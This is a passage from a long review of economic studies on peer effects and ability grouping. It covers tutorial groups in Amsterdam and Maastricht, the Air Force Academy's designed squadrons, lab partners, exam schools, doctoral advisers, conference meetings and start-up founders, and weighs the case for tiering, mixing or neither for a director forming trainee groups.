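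In a simple linear-in-means model, a rise of 1 SD in the average ability of a student's group went with a rise of only 0.05 SD in credits, which could easily be chance. Clear effects appeared once the model also included the spread of ability in the group and allowed weak and strong students to respond differently. Students below the median did better in groups with a higher average and worse in groups with a wider spread, while students above the median hardly responded to either.

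Booij and colleagues then used this model to predict the effect of rearranging the university's whole intake. The table shows the predicted change in credits compared with mixed groups, in standard deviations (SD).

| Arrangement | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate tiers | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Lowest third apart, the rest together | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
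| Middle third apart, lowest and highest together | −0.03 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Highest third apart, the rest together | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.08 |

None of the figures for the highest third is statistically distinguishable from zero. The prediction for keeping the middle third apart resembles what happened when Carrell and colleagues tried it at the Academy, where the middle students gained and the weakest did not benefit.

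The journal version, *Ability Peer Effects in University* (2017), puts the average gain from three tiers at 0.19 SD for low- and medium-ability students. It also predicts that their dropout rate would fall by 12 percentage points from a base of about 60%, compared with 15 points in the working paper. "Dropout" here means earning fewer than 45 credits, which barred a student from the second year. These predictions come from a fitted model. The university never put one whole intake into three tiers and compared it with a mixed intake, as the Kenyan schools and Cape Town did in different ways.

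#### Where the predicted gain comes from

The working paper's coefficients show how a weak student can gain by losing strong classmates. Let m be the average ability of the rest of the group and s its spread, both in SD. For a student whose own ability is 1 SD below average, the predicted change in credits compared with a mixed group (m = 0, s = 1) is

0.37·m + 0.12·m² − 0.25·(s − 1) − 0.18·(s − 1)² + 0.54·m·(s − 1)

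Suppose a tiered group has an average of m = −1 and a spread of s = 0.3, close to the lowest average and the smallest spread in the experiment. A student in it loses 0.25 SD from the two terms in m alone and gains 0.09 SD from the two terms in s alone. The last term, which combines average and spread, adds 0.38 SD, for a net gain of 0.22 SD.

The prediction therefore depends mostly on the last term, which implies that weak classmates do much less harm when everyone in the group is close in level. The evidence that group composition affects credits is strong when all the terms are taken together (p < 0.001), but the coefficients behind this term are imprecise.

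The estimated gain from three tiers was smaller when Booij and colleagues described groups in other ways. Averaged over all students, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06 SD when they replaced the average and spread with the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the top and bottom quarters). When they used the shares of low, middle and high students, it was 0.09 SD and no longer statistically significant. Concerned by this disagreement, they turned to methods that assume less about the shape of the relationship. Two of the three resulting estimates were about 0.2 SD and the third was 0.03, all with wide margins of error. Every estimate of the Amsterdam gain was positive, but they varied so much that its size is less certain than its direction.

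#### Who spoke up, and what the tutors did

Booij and colleagues surveyed the students three months into each year, and about 70% replied. The researchers combined the answers into six indices and used the same model to predict how three tiers would affect each one. The model predicted increases in two indices for the weakest third. Interaction with other students, which covered studying together and giving or receiving help, would rise by 0.30 SD, and involvement would rise by 0.36 SD. The involvement index covered how often people in the group asked questions, whether the student disliked asking them, whether the others' level was discouraging, and whether noise made it hard to concentrate.

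These answers fit the claim that weaker people take part more among others at their level, but they cannot show that taking part earned the extra credits. Under three tiers, the strongest third rated their group about 0.25 SD lower on atmosphere and on how much they learned from fellow students, although tiering did not reduce their credits. Bertoni and Nisticò reanalysed the experiment in *Rank Concerns, Peer Effects, and Ability Tracking in University* (2018) and attributed part of the weak students' gain to their higher rank within a tiered group.

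The survey found no evidence that tutors aimed their teaching better in tiered groups. Students in those groups were no less likely to find the tutor too fast or too slow, and no more likely to find the tutor stimulating. A tutor typically taught three or four groups in the same subject, all preparing for the same exam, and may have repeated the same lesson. The case for tiering therefore relies on the Kenya experiment for evidence that teachers can aim better at a uniform group, and on the Amsterdam experiment for evidence that weak students join in more.

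### Discussion groups in Maastricht

*Understanding Peer Effects* (Feld and Zölitz, 2015) provides a partial check from another Dutch business school. It analyses 39,813 course grades of 7,672 students at Maastricht University. Schedulers assigned students to sections of about 13 at random, except to resolve timetable clashes and balance nationalities. Much of the teaching was tutor-guided discussion. Students raised questions at the end of one session, studied on their own, and explained their answers to each other at the next.

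On average, a rise of 1 SD in the earlier grades of a student's section raised the student's own grade by only 0.013 SD. But the effect differed between weak students and the rest. Feld and Zölitz divided students into thirds by earlier grades and estimated the effect of replacing middle peers with high or low ones. In a group of fifteen peers, replacing three middle students with three high students lowered the grade of a student in the lowest third by about 0.03 SD. That estimate is only marginally significant on its own (p < 0.10), but it differs significantly from the small positive estimates for middle and high students.

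Advocates of tiering can cite this as evidence that very strong peers do not help weak students. But it does not show that weak students belong together. Weak students in Maastricht did best with middling peers, and replacing three of those peers with low students hurt them almost exactly as much as replacing three with high ones.

The estimates imply that, compared with even mixing, full tiering would lower results by 0.04 SD for the lowest third and 0.02 SD for the middle third, and raise them by 0.06 SD for the highest third, leaving the average unchanged. The exact numbers deserve little weight because this comparison extrapolates well beyond the sections that chance produced. Still, the pattern is the opposite of the one in Amsterdam, where weak and middle students gained from tiering.

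In course evaluations, weak students rated the interaction in their section more highly when it contained more high-achieving peers, although they earned lower grades in those sections. The ratings give no sign that strong peers silenced weak ones, but only 38% of students answered, and stronger students answered more often. Feld and Zölitz also found no change in tutor ratings or reported study hours that could account for the lower grades.

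### Why Amsterdam and Cape Town disagree

Amsterdam and Cape Town are the most direct conflict in the evidence on university students. Garlick found that tiered dormitories lowered weaker students' grades by 0.24 SD, while Booij and colleagues predict that tiered tutorial groups would raise weak students' credits by about 0.20 SD. The table sets these results beside the other experiments, including the Sudoku groups in *How Do Peers Impact Learning?*

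| Setting | People per group | Main source of instruction in the group | Effect of tiering on weaker members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town dormitories | 123 | None | −0.24 SD |
| Amsterdam tutorials | 40 | Tutor | +0.20 SD (predicted) |
| Kenyan classes | 43 | Teacher | +0.16 SD |
| Maastricht sections | 13 | Discussion, guided by a tutor | −0.04 SD (extrapolated) |
| Sudoku groups | 4 | Other players | −0.28 SD (in the gain from talking) |

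One experiment took place in classrooms and the other in residences, but that cannot fully explain why their results differed. The setting could matter because a wide range of ability is a disadvantage when forty people in a tutorial must share one lesson and one set of questions, while a dormitory has no lesson to pitch too high or too low. But the Air Force Academy's squadrons were residential, and putting weak students with strong ones failed there, as the Amsterdam model would predict. Maastricht's sections were classrooms, and its weak students showed no sign of benefiting from being taught together.

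Group size explains even less, since tiering appears to help weaker members in groups of about 40 and to hurt them in both smaller and larger ones. A large mixed dormitory might still do no harm because everyone in it can find friends at their own level, which is harder in a small class. Booij and colleagues tested group size using the differences that arose when enrolled students never appeared, and found that it made no difference to credits. Those absences changed a group by only a few people, so the test cannot show whether a group of 40 works differently from one of 123.

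The range of ability is a more promising explanation, because Cape Town's tiers each covered a much wider range. The dormmates of top-quarter students averaged 0.93 SD higher in ability than those of bottom-quarter students. If ability is roughly normally distributed, that gap implies a spread of about 0.8 SD within a typical dormitory. Tiering had lowered the average ability of weaker students' dormmates by 0.27 SD, but the dormitories were still fairly mixed.

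Putting those numbers (m = −0.27, s = 0.8) into the Amsterdam formula gives a change of about −0.02 SD, practically zero. The model thus predicts no benefit from tiering as loose as Cape Town's, because weak students would lose able peers without gaining much uniformity. Kenya also fits this explanation, since the spread in its lower sections was only about 0.5 SD. But loose tiering cannot explain the whole difference, because a loss of 0.24 SD is far larger than the formula predicts.

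The students' absolute level may also matter. Booij and colleagues note that even the weakest Amsterdam students came from roughly the top fifth of their age group. Such students may be able to solve each other's problems, which real beginners could not do. This is a conjecture, because no common test links the Amsterdam and Cape Town students. The Kenyan pupils who gained from tiering are evidence against it, since they were certainly beginners.

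The findings may also differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Garlick measured grades, whereas the Amsterdam gain was mainly in credits, which depend on taking and passing exams. In Amsterdam, the predicted effect of three tiers on the weakest third's average grade was 0.13 SD, with a standard error almost as large. Tiering there may have done more to keep weak students from giving up than to improve what they knew.

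The explanation that fits the most cases is that the effect of tiering depends on what peers do together. In Amsterdam and Kenya, a teacher supplied the knowledge, and classmates affected the pace of the lesson or the willingness to take part. In the Sudoku groups, players could learn only from each other while practising, and tiering took the best players away from the weakest. Cape Town's dormmates seem to have passed on study habits and practical advice, which weaker students may have been less able to get from each other. Maastricht combined a tutor with teaching by peers, and its results fall between the two patterns.

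The best experimental support for this explanation comes from the Sudoku study, where tiering reduced learning when people talked but had no significant effect when they practised alone. The study varied the activity but kept the people and the task similar. The explanation was applied to the differences between Amsterdam, Cape Town and Maastricht only after those results were known, and nobody has assigned the same students to tiered and mixed groups for both taught classes and joint projects. If the explanation is right, a programme with a taught course followed by team research could tier the course, provided that the lower groups get instructors who want to teach them, and mix the project teams.

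## The case that group composition matters little

Sceptics think both sides of the argument over tiering exaggerate how much a group affects its members. In their view, a good group mostly contains people who would have done well anywhere. If eight of the forty trainees go on to write good papers, and all eight were in one group, an observer will credit the group, even though they might have written the same papers in eight different groups. Sceptics would have the director form groups quickly, at random if necessary, and put the effort into selecting trainees, teaching them or funding their projects.

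This position requires only that peers have a small influence on skill compared with a person's own ability, and that regrouping be a poor use of effort compared with the alternatives. Several careful studies address the size of peer influence, but hardly any compare regrouping with better teaching or more money.

### Chemistry partners drawn from a beaker

Fairlie and colleagues produced the most direct evidence for the sceptics by randomly pairing students in introductory chemistry laboratories. From 2015 to 2019, students drew numbered slips from a beaker on the first day, and those with matching numbers became partners, which produced about 3,500 pairs. Partners did the laboratory work together but completed their assignments and quizzes separately. Their final scores correlated at only 0.19, so graders were evidently not giving each pair a joint mark.

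The design rules out several other explanations for a peer effect. Every section used the same curriculum and equipment, and the researchers compared students only within sections, where they had the same instructor. The university graded on an absolute scale, so nobody could lose marks by helping a partner.

The experiment also shows how much the built-in negative correlation between random partners can bias estimates of peer effects. In a section of 18, that correlation is about −0.06. When Fairlie and colleagues used the ordinary method to relate students' decisions to drop the course to their partners' decisions, they got a statistically significant estimate of −0.055, which would mean that students were less likely to leave if their partner left. When they kept only one member of each pair as a subject, the estimate was 0.010 and not statistically significant.

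Partners' ability made almost no difference to students' scores. Students scored 0.009 SD lower (95% CI −0.06 to 0.04) when their partner's earlier grade average was one point higher, the difference between a B and an A. By comparison, students whose own earlier average was one point higher scored 0.81 SD higher. Stronger partners also did not make students more likely to pass, continue to organic chemistry or choose a scientific major.

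In case earlier grades were the wrong measure of ability, Fairlie and colleagues also measured partners by their scores in the same course. A partner who scored 1 SD higher raised a student's score by 0.066 SD, and they could rule out effects as large as 0.106 SD. Even 0.066 is probably too high, because students also affect their partners' scores (the reflection problem).

These margins are narrow, but the course was very different from research. Students followed set procedures, and their average grade was 3.83 out of 4, so most had little room to improve however good their partner was. The partnerships also lasted only one term, whereas a doctoral student may spend five years working on unsolved problems beside the same labmates and has far more to learn from them.

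#### Weak partners

An average effect near zero can hide larger effects on particular students, as it did in the Amsterdam tutorials. Fairlie and colleagues looked for such effects by dividing both students and partners into three levels. When they measured partners by their scores in the course, low-level students did 0.24 SD worse with a low-level partner than with a middle-level one, middle-level students did 0.11 SD worse, and high-level students did not do measurably worse.

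Taken literally, these estimates favour mixing. For two weak and two strong students working in pairs, a rough calculation from the estimates gives an average score 0.16 SD higher when each weak student works with a strong one than when students are paired with others of similar ability. However, a director has to form the pairs before the course starts, when nobody knows the scores. With estimates based on partners' earlier grades, which a director would have, the advantage of mixing shrinks to 0.025 SD, and none of the estimates behind that figure is distinguishable from zero. Some students may lower their partners' scores, but earlier grades did not show which ones.

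### Classes within the same medical school

Medical training is closer to a doctorate in length and intensity. In *Peer Effects in Medical School*, Arcidiacono and Nicholson used data on everyone who graduated from an American medical school between 1996 and 1998 to examine whether the abilities and preferences of students' classmates affected their own academic achievement and choice of specialty. They found positive peer effects at first, but these disappeared when they controlled for fixed differences between schools.

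Suppose one school has abler students than another and better examination results. Classmates could explain the better results, but so could the school's teaching or its choice of applicants. To remove such differences between schools, a researcher gives each school its own constant in the model, so that the estimate depends only on comparisons between classes at the same school. If a school's 1997 class happens to be abler than its 1996 class, the teaching has probably changed little, so a student of given ability should do better in the 1997 class if classmates matter.

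Arcidiacono and Nicholson show that this method gives an upper bound on peer effects in their data, so any remaining bias would make classmates look more important than they were. They also found no evidence that weaker students gained more from their peers than stronger ones did, which counts against the usual argument for mixing. Like other studies of large classes, the comparison is limited because average ability seldom varies much from year to year and students choose their own friends. There was some evidence that these students chose friends along gender lines.

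### Applicants just above and below a cut-off

The evidence above does not cover selective admission, which is hard to study by lottery because selective schools want to choose their pupils. *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2012) used admission cut-offs instead. Boston and New York each have three long-established public "exam schools", which admit pupils largely or entirely by test results. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same ability, like the Kenyan pupils on either side of the line between sections, so the offer of a place probably causes any later difference between them. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*.

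An offer of admission gave applicants much higher-scoring schoolmates. At the three Boston cut-offs, peers' average earlier score rose by 0.4 to 0.7 SD. In New York, it rose by about 0.5 SD at Brooklyn Technical High School and about 0.2 SD at the two more selective schools.

Admission offers barely changed applicants' scores. Across all three Boston schools and all the grades tested, an offer changed English scores by 0.002 SD (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.05) and lowered mathematics scores by 0.057 SD (−0.10 to −0.01). The New York estimate for advanced English was also close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.01. Boston offers had no clear effect on SAT scores or on admission to highly competitive colleges.

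Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues did find one substantial gain, in tenth-grade English. A Boston offer raised scores by 0.12 SD (0.05 to 0.19), and by 0.17 SD among Black and Hispanic applicants. Lower English scores in seventh and eighth grade offset this gain in the overall average.

A cut-off study directly measures the effect only on borderline applicants, and the most able pupils might benefit more. To check, the researchers looked separately at applicants who had narrowly passed or failed the entrance test but scored in the top quarter of applicants on an earlier state test. Many of them had probably just had a bad day at the entrance test. Admission did not consistently benefit this group either.

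Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues argue that, besides abler pupils, exam schools had better facilities and more demanding courses, which should have raised scores and made peers look more helpful than they were. But for seventh-grade applicants at the least selective Boston school, an offer also meant moving from about 12 pupils per teacher to about 20, which could have cancelled a benefit from abler classmates. This cannot explain the results at the Boston Latin School, the most selective of the three, where the ratio hardly changed. Applicants' new peers there had earlier mathematics scores 0.8 SD higher, and applicants still did not gain.

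Results from other countries are mixed. In their review of earlier work, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report large gains at selective schools in Trinidad and Tobago, modest gains in the United Kingdom and none in China, where the study used admission lotteries. Selective schools in Romania raised scores on the school-leaving exam, but peers probably didn't cause the gains, because admission changed pupils' peers so little. The "elite illusion" is well supported for the Boston and New York schools, but some selective schools elsewhere do produce gains.

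### Advisers and students in eight economics programmes

In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2024) measured research output itself, linking about 8,000 economics graduates of eight elite American universities to their doctoral advisers and later publications. They studied advisers, not fellow students, but their work raises the same question of whether working with successful people makes someone successful or whether successful people attract those who would have succeeded anyway.

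Their main outcome was the number of papers a graduate published in 137 highly cited journals in the six years after the doctorate. The average was 1.56, and about half published none. After adjusting for university and graduation year, students with at least one adviser in the top tenth for recent publications published 0.70 more papers than other students. Those with an adviser in the top tenth for number of recent students published 0.47 more.

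Sorting alone could produce such differences. Suppose a department has two advisers, neither of whom affects how much students publish. Five students who will each write three papers choose the famous adviser, and five who will each write one paper choose the other. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that the famous adviser adds two papers per student. If a less famous colleague then replaces that adviser, the department's graduates still average two papers each, so comparing whole graduating classes would correctly show no effect.

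Angrist and Diederichs made both comparisons. In the school-level comparison, they tested whether a university's graduates published more on average in periods when its advisers had stronger records. The table shows the change in a graduate's number of papers, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors. Each estimate holds the other adviser characteristics fixed.

| Adviser characteristic | Comparing students | Comparing graduating classes |
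|---|---|---|
| One more recent paper by the adviser | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.11) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) |
| One more recent student | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| One more paper per past student | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.36) | 0.05 (−0.34 to 0.44) |

The benefit of an adviser who publishes a lot remains in the school-level comparison, although a well-known researcher may also attract stronger applicants to the university, and the comparison does not correct for this. The apparent benefit of an adviser whose past students did well falls from 0.28 papers to 0.05, as sceptics would expect if such advisers simply attract promising students. Universities that hired advisers whose past students had been outstandingly successful also showed little sign of improvement in their graduates' output.

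Still, the interval from −0.34 to 0.44 includes both zero and the original 0.28, so the school-level analysis cannot distinguish between these advisers having no effect and having a fairly large one. The study provides even less evidence about fellow students. Its only measure of working with them was whether a student had published a paper with a classmate by the year of graduation, and just 61 of 5,676 graduates had. The school-level estimate for this was 0.55 extra papers with a standard error of 3.04, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

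Newer work on advisers has the same difficulty. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that students of early-career advisers publish more and receive more citations, while students of late-career advisers score slightly higher on a measure of how disruptive their research is. These associations could arise because early-career advisers train students to publish more, or because students who are keen to publish choose early-career advisers.

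### Whether selection is the better investment

Better selection helps the field only if stronger trainees gain more from the programme or could not have entered the field without it. So if successful programmes mostly admit people who would have succeeded anyway, their success alone is not a reason to spend more on choosing trainees. Suppose a fellowship adds half a paper to anybody's output, and it admits someone who would have written three papers without it instead of someone who would have written one. Its alumni record improves by two papers, but the field gains nothing from the change, because both people would have written those papers anyway and the fellowship still adds only half a paper.

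Evidence from the economics programmes also gives little support to tighter selection. Angrist and Diederichs found that the programmes became more selective and better funded over about three decades, while output per graduate changed little. When a university's graduating class was larger, the class produced about 1.6 more papers for each additional student (1.2 to 1.9), almost exactly the average output per graduate. They conclude that departments could increase their research output cheaply by admitting more students.

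That conclusion is safer for a single department than for a whole field. Graduates of these eight universities wrote about half the articles in the top six economics journals in 2020. Those journals have limited space, so some of the extra papers might displace papers by other people. The estimate comes from ordinary variation in class size, so it may not hold for a programme that doubles its intake.

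The sceptics' advice also depends on how much work regrouping takes. Designing groups by interview and repeated testing takes staff time that might be better spent on supervision. But a director has to put forty people into groups anyway, and sorting a list of existing scores takes about as long as shuffling it. When regrouping takes so little work, even a gain of 0.05 SD would be worth having if the director knew which arrangement produced it.

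## Whether people work with the peers they are given

A director can spread eight experienced trainees across four groups of ten, but the trainees choose whom to ask for help and whom to eat with. If the two experienced members of a group mostly work with each other, the other eight gain little. The three positions on grouping differ on how much this self-sorting matters. The case for mixing depends on weak and strong members working together. Advocates of tiering expect people to drift towards others at their own level however they are grouped, and sceptics can add that this makes the assignment unimportant.

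The main evidence is the failed attempt by Carrell and colleagues to design better squadrons at the US Air Force Academy.

### The designed squadrons

Carrell and colleagues began with the graduating classes of 2005 to 2010, which the Academy had divided into squadrons at random. First-year students all take the same required courses and exams, in classrooms that mix students from every squadron, so differences in grades between squadrons don't come from easier courses or better teachers. The researchers predicted each student's first-year grades from test scores, school records and other background information, and divided the students into thirds by predicted grades. They then estimated how each third responded to having squadron mates with high verbal scores, meaning scores in the top quarter of the class on the verbal section of the SAT, an American college entrance test.

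For students in the lowest third, the coefficient on the share of high-verbal squadron mates was 0.464, with a standard error of 0.150. A ten-percentage-point increase in that share, or about three people in a squadron of thirty, raised a weak student's grade average by about 0.046 points. The estimates for the middle and highest thirds were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, these results meant that the Academy could help its weakest students without hurting anyone else.

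The Academy's leaders wanted to do that because about 20% of students were on academic probation. At the superintendent's direction, Carrell and colleagues designed squadrons for a randomly chosen half of the students who entered in 2007 and 2008. The other half went into squadrons by the usual lottery. For the designed squadrons, a computer program maximized the smallest share of high-verbal squadron mates that any weak student had, while keeping the squadrons equal in size and spreading women, athletes, ethnic minorities and graduates of preparatory schools evenly among them.

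The program produced two kinds of squadron. One combined many weak students with many high-verbal students and had few in between. The other consisted largely of the middling students the program had taken out of the first. On average, 38% of a weak student's squadron mates were high-verbal in the designed squadrons, compared with 28% in the earlier random squadrons.

The final comparison covers 1,219 students in designed squadrons and 1,228 in random ones. The table gives changes in grade points and in standard deviations, taking one standard deviation of grades as about 0.65 points.

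| Third of class by predicted grades | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +0.053 | −0.061 (p = 0.055) | −0.09 |
| Middle | +0.016 | +0.082 (p = 0.041) | +0.13 |
| Highest | +0.003 | −0.012 (not significant) | −0.02 |

The weakest students lost slightly more than they were expected to gain, and the students who benefited were those the design had separated from them. The average over all students barely changed, and none of these effects is large. The loss was mainly among men, whose grades dropped by 0.094 points, while women in the lowest third had a small gain that could be due to chance.

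### Chance, fragile estimates and changing times

Carrell and colleagues tested three simple explanations for the failure. The first was bad luck. They simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming the coefficient of 0.464 was correct. The weakest third did worse in only 39 simulations, and the loss was significant at the 10% level, as it was in reality, in only one. The gap of 0.114 points between the predicted gain and the actual loss is also statistically significant. The evidence that the design failed to produce the predicted gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm, because the loss of 0.061 points is a borderline result on its own.

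To check whether the original coefficient was a fluke, the researchers re-estimated it in a model with 30 peer coefficients, which also covered squadron mates' mathematics scores, school records, leadership and fitness. The coefficient hardly changed, and it was also positive and significant when they split the earlier classes into two periods.

Student life might also have changed by 2007, for example because texting and Facebook made it easier to keep up with chosen friends. If so, peer effects should also have changed in the random squadrons of the same two classes. The estimate for weak students there was 0.769, if anything higher than before, but its standard error of 0.426 makes this check weaker than the others. Using the estimates from these random squadrons, the researchers again predicted a gain from the design, of 0.067 points. The old pattern apparently still held in the random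 squadrons and failed only in the designed ones.

### Whom the weak students chose

A year or two later, Carrell and colleagues asked the students to name up to five people they had studied with in their first year and up to five they had spent free time with. About a quarter gave usable answers. Stronger students were more likely to reply, but the effect on weak students' grades was −0.055 among those who replied, close to the figure for all weak students.

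These answers need careful reading because the design changed which peers were available. In a group of twelve trainees with four weak members, a weak trainee who picks a study partner at random will pick another weak one 27% of the time. With six weak members, the chance rises to 45%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Carrell and colleagues therefore calculated how students' contacts would have differed if everyone had chosen at random within their squadron. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between weak students in designed squadrons and weak students in random ones.

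| Share of contacts who had | Study partners, actual | Study partners, if random | Friends, actual | Friends, if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low predicted grades | +17.1 | +12.5 | +20.1 | +13.5 |
| Middle predicted grades | −21.4 | −10.5 | −10.5 | −11.4 |
| High predicted grades | +4.2 | −2.0 | −9.5 | −2.2 |
| High verbal scores | +6.4 | +10.3 | +0.4 | +11.2 |

The friendship figures are good evidence of self-sorting. If weak students had made friends at random, the share of their friends with high verbal scores would have risen by 11.2 points, but it hardly rose. A partial list of roommates also gives some support. Students could choose their roommates from the second semester, and weak students in designed squadrons chose a roommate with high predicted grades 9.5 points less often than those in random squadrons. Availability explains only 4.7 points of that difference. Students with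 high predicted grades in designed squadrons also avoided weak students.

The figures for study partners are less clear, although study partners presumably matter more for grades. Most of the increase in weak study partners, 12.5 of the 17.1 points, came from availability. Weak students named fewer high-verbal partners than they would have by choosing at random, but more partners with high predicted grades. The biggest change was the loss of middling study partners. Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, that weak students do well in ordinary squadrons partly because middling students are there. A middling student may be easier to approach than a strong one, or may bring weak and strong students into the same study group.

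### What the failure rules out

The experiment is strong evidence against using small differences among randomly formed groups to predict the results of a large redesign. The problem was hard to foresee. Weak students in the designed squadrons had at most 41% high-verbal squadron mates, which was within the range already seen, since some earlier random squadrons had reached 50%. But the designed squadrons combined many strong students and many weak ones with very few in between, which was new.

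Even searching the old records for similar squadrons would have given no warning. Only 213 of the 4,638 records for weak students came from squadrons with fewer than six middling students, and grades in those squadrons were slightly higher than usual. Carrell and colleagues say they know of no reliable way to use such estimates to design groups. This is less of a problem for the Amsterdam experiment because its groups were deliberately varied.

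The arrangement that failed in the experiment was more extreme than ordinary mixing, because it grouped weak students with strong ones and put much of the middle in a tier of its own. The weakest third did better in the random squadrons, which mixed weak, middling and strong students, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing fails. Advocates of tiering can point out that the middle third gained from the separation, though advocates of mixing can answer that it harmed the weakest students. For a director who mainly wants to help weak trainees, the result is a reason to keep middling trainees in their groups.

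### Arranging who meets whom

A director who worries about self-sorting can assign meetings as well as groups. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) tested assigned meetings at Harvard Medical School in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. In early 2012, researchers who wanted to apply for a medical imaging grant had to attend one of three evening events. The 402 participants, who included postdocs as well as faculty, spent 90 minutes in breakout rooms of 28 to 43 people. In each room, half the participants stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Boudreau and colleagues assigned the rooms at random, so they could compare pairs who shared a room with pairs who attended the same night in different rooms.

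Sharing a room raised the chance that two people applied for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of about 75%. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, compared with about 11 expected without any effect. Everyone had received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so the extra applications seem to have come from meeting in person. With so few pairs, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but their simplest comparison is significant only at the 10% level, which implies an interval that includes zero.

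Sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application from 0.35% to 0.94% for pairs in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, but made no detectable difference for pairs in different areas. This gives a director reason to doubt that a mixed group will produce collaborations across unrelated topics, although it concerns differences in subject, not ability.

Smaller meetings seem to have much larger effects. In *Catalyzing collaborations*, Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021) studied Scialog conferences, three-day events at which about 50 early-career scientists attend assigned discussions and then form teams to write proposals. The algorithm that drew up the timetable also found many others that were almost as good. For one conference, the researchers collected 2,500 timetables the organisers could have used and calculated how much contact the pairs who eventually teamed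 up would have had under each. In more than 99% of them, these pairs would have had less contact than they actually did. If contact made no difference to who teamed up, the figure should have been about 50%.

Zajdela and colleagues then looked at pairs who had not known each other beforehand. The odds of teaming up were nearly nine times as high for pairs who shared a small session of three or four people (0.15) as for pairs who did not share one but would have under an alternative timetable (0.017). The organisers chose the timetable from near-equivalent versions, which comes close to assigning sessions at random.

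Group size is one likely reason the Scialog effect is so much larger than Harvard's, because a person can talk properly to two or three others in half an hour but not to forty. The rules also differed: Scialog participants formed teams with each other at the end of the conference, whereas Harvard applicants could work with people who had not attended, and 66% of applications included only one attendee.

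Bringing all three people together at once may help a team of three form. In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) compared the 52 trios that formed teams at four Scialog conferences with about 114,000 possible trios that did not. About half an hour together in a group of three was associated with 22 times higher odds of becoming a team, while the same amount of contact between only two of the three was associated with 2.4 times higher odds. Zajdela and Landry note that this analysis does not establish cause.

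Being assigned to a team can also help people form ties outside it. Kasy, Linos and Mobasseri (2026) studied a large professional services firm that randomly assigned new hires to project teams within each office. Two people were considerably more likely to form a tie if they had contacts in common. A few well-chosen pairings might therefore lead to other ties that the director didn't arrange.

All this shows that organisers can influence who works together, but it is much weaker evidence that the participants do better research as a result. At Harvard, reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and from pairs who had not. At Scialog, the amount of contact between team members had no significant effect on whether their proposal won funding. Neither study tested whether anyone had become a more skilled researcher.

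### Advice between founders

Experiments in start-up training come closer to measuring what people learn from an assigned peer. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) randomly paired 100 founders of Indian technology firms at a three-day retreat. Partners spent about two days advising each other on managing staff and growing their firms. Beforehand, the founders had reported how often they did things such as setting shared goals and giving employees feedback. The researchers combined each founder's answers into an index of how actively that founder managed people.

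Two years later, founders whose partner had scored 1 SD higher on this index had firms that employed 28% more people and were 10 percentage points more likely to have survived. A difference of 1 SD is roughly that between doing these tasks monthly and weekly. For the median firm, this meant about 2.5 extra employees and a rise in the chance of survival from 75% to 85%. Interviews in the first year showed that founders with active partners had made more changes to how they managed people, which supports the view that the advice itself mattered.

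These are large effects for two days of conversation, and they come from only 50 pairs. Active managers also tended to run larger firms and to have attended better business programmes. Chatterji and colleagues found that controlling for partners' experience and firm size did not change the results, but, as Krauth's argument implies, the partners may also have differed in unmeasured ways. Assigned advice can also do damage. Founders with passive partners were more likely to fail, which the researchers expected because managers are poor judges of their own practices.

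Founders who had an MBA or had been through a start-up accelerator or incubator responded little to their partner's advice, good or bad. Their formal training may have already given them what a good partner could offer, or made them more sceptical. This result agrees with the mixing advocates' view that people with less knowledge gain more from peers. However, it comes from comparing founders with and without training, and the training was not randomly assigned.

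Existing friendships can reduce the effect of new peers. *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance* (Hasan and Koning, 2019) reports an experiment at a start-up bootcamp where teams worked near one another. Among teams whose members knew few other participants, those whose neighbours performed 1 SD better built product prototypes that were two-thirds of an SD better. Teams whose members already knew many people interacted less with their neighbours and were unaffected by their neighbours' performance. People who arrive with many contacts may also differ in other ways, such as experience. Hasan and Koning link their result to the Academy's failure, because in both cases people's choice of whom to spend time with limited what the organisers could achieve.

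Distance within a building can have a similar effect. Roche, Oettl and Catalini, in *Coworking in Close Proximity*, studied 251 start-ups that were randomly assigned office space in a large American co-working hub. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it. Start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors did. A director who wants two trainees to exchange methods could therefore seat them together, which takes less effort than redesigning the groups.

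People can work together without learning much from each other. The chemistry students in the study by Fairlie and colleagues had little choice of partner, yet their partners' ability hardly affected their scores. Those students were following set procedures, however, whereas the founders were discussing unsolved problems in their own firms, and some of the founders' partners had already dealt with similar problems. If that difference explains the results, a director should have trainees work in pairs on a problem that one of them already knows how to approach, and the director can't tell from test scores who that is.

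## Whether strong peers discourage people: rank, competition and dropout

A trainee who works beside someone much better can learn a lot and still decide they aren't suited to research. Most of the studies described so far measured only the net effect of the learning and the discouragement. One way to separate the two is to look at a person's rank within the group.

Suppose a director splits forty trainees by ability into an upper and a lower group of twenty. The twentieth trainee ranks last in the upper group, while the twenty-first, who is almost equally able, ranks first in the lower group but has weaker peers. Mixed groups avoid this jump, but the weakest trainees still rank near the bottom of any group they join. Under either arrangement, a person who moves to a stronger group gets better peers but a lower rank.

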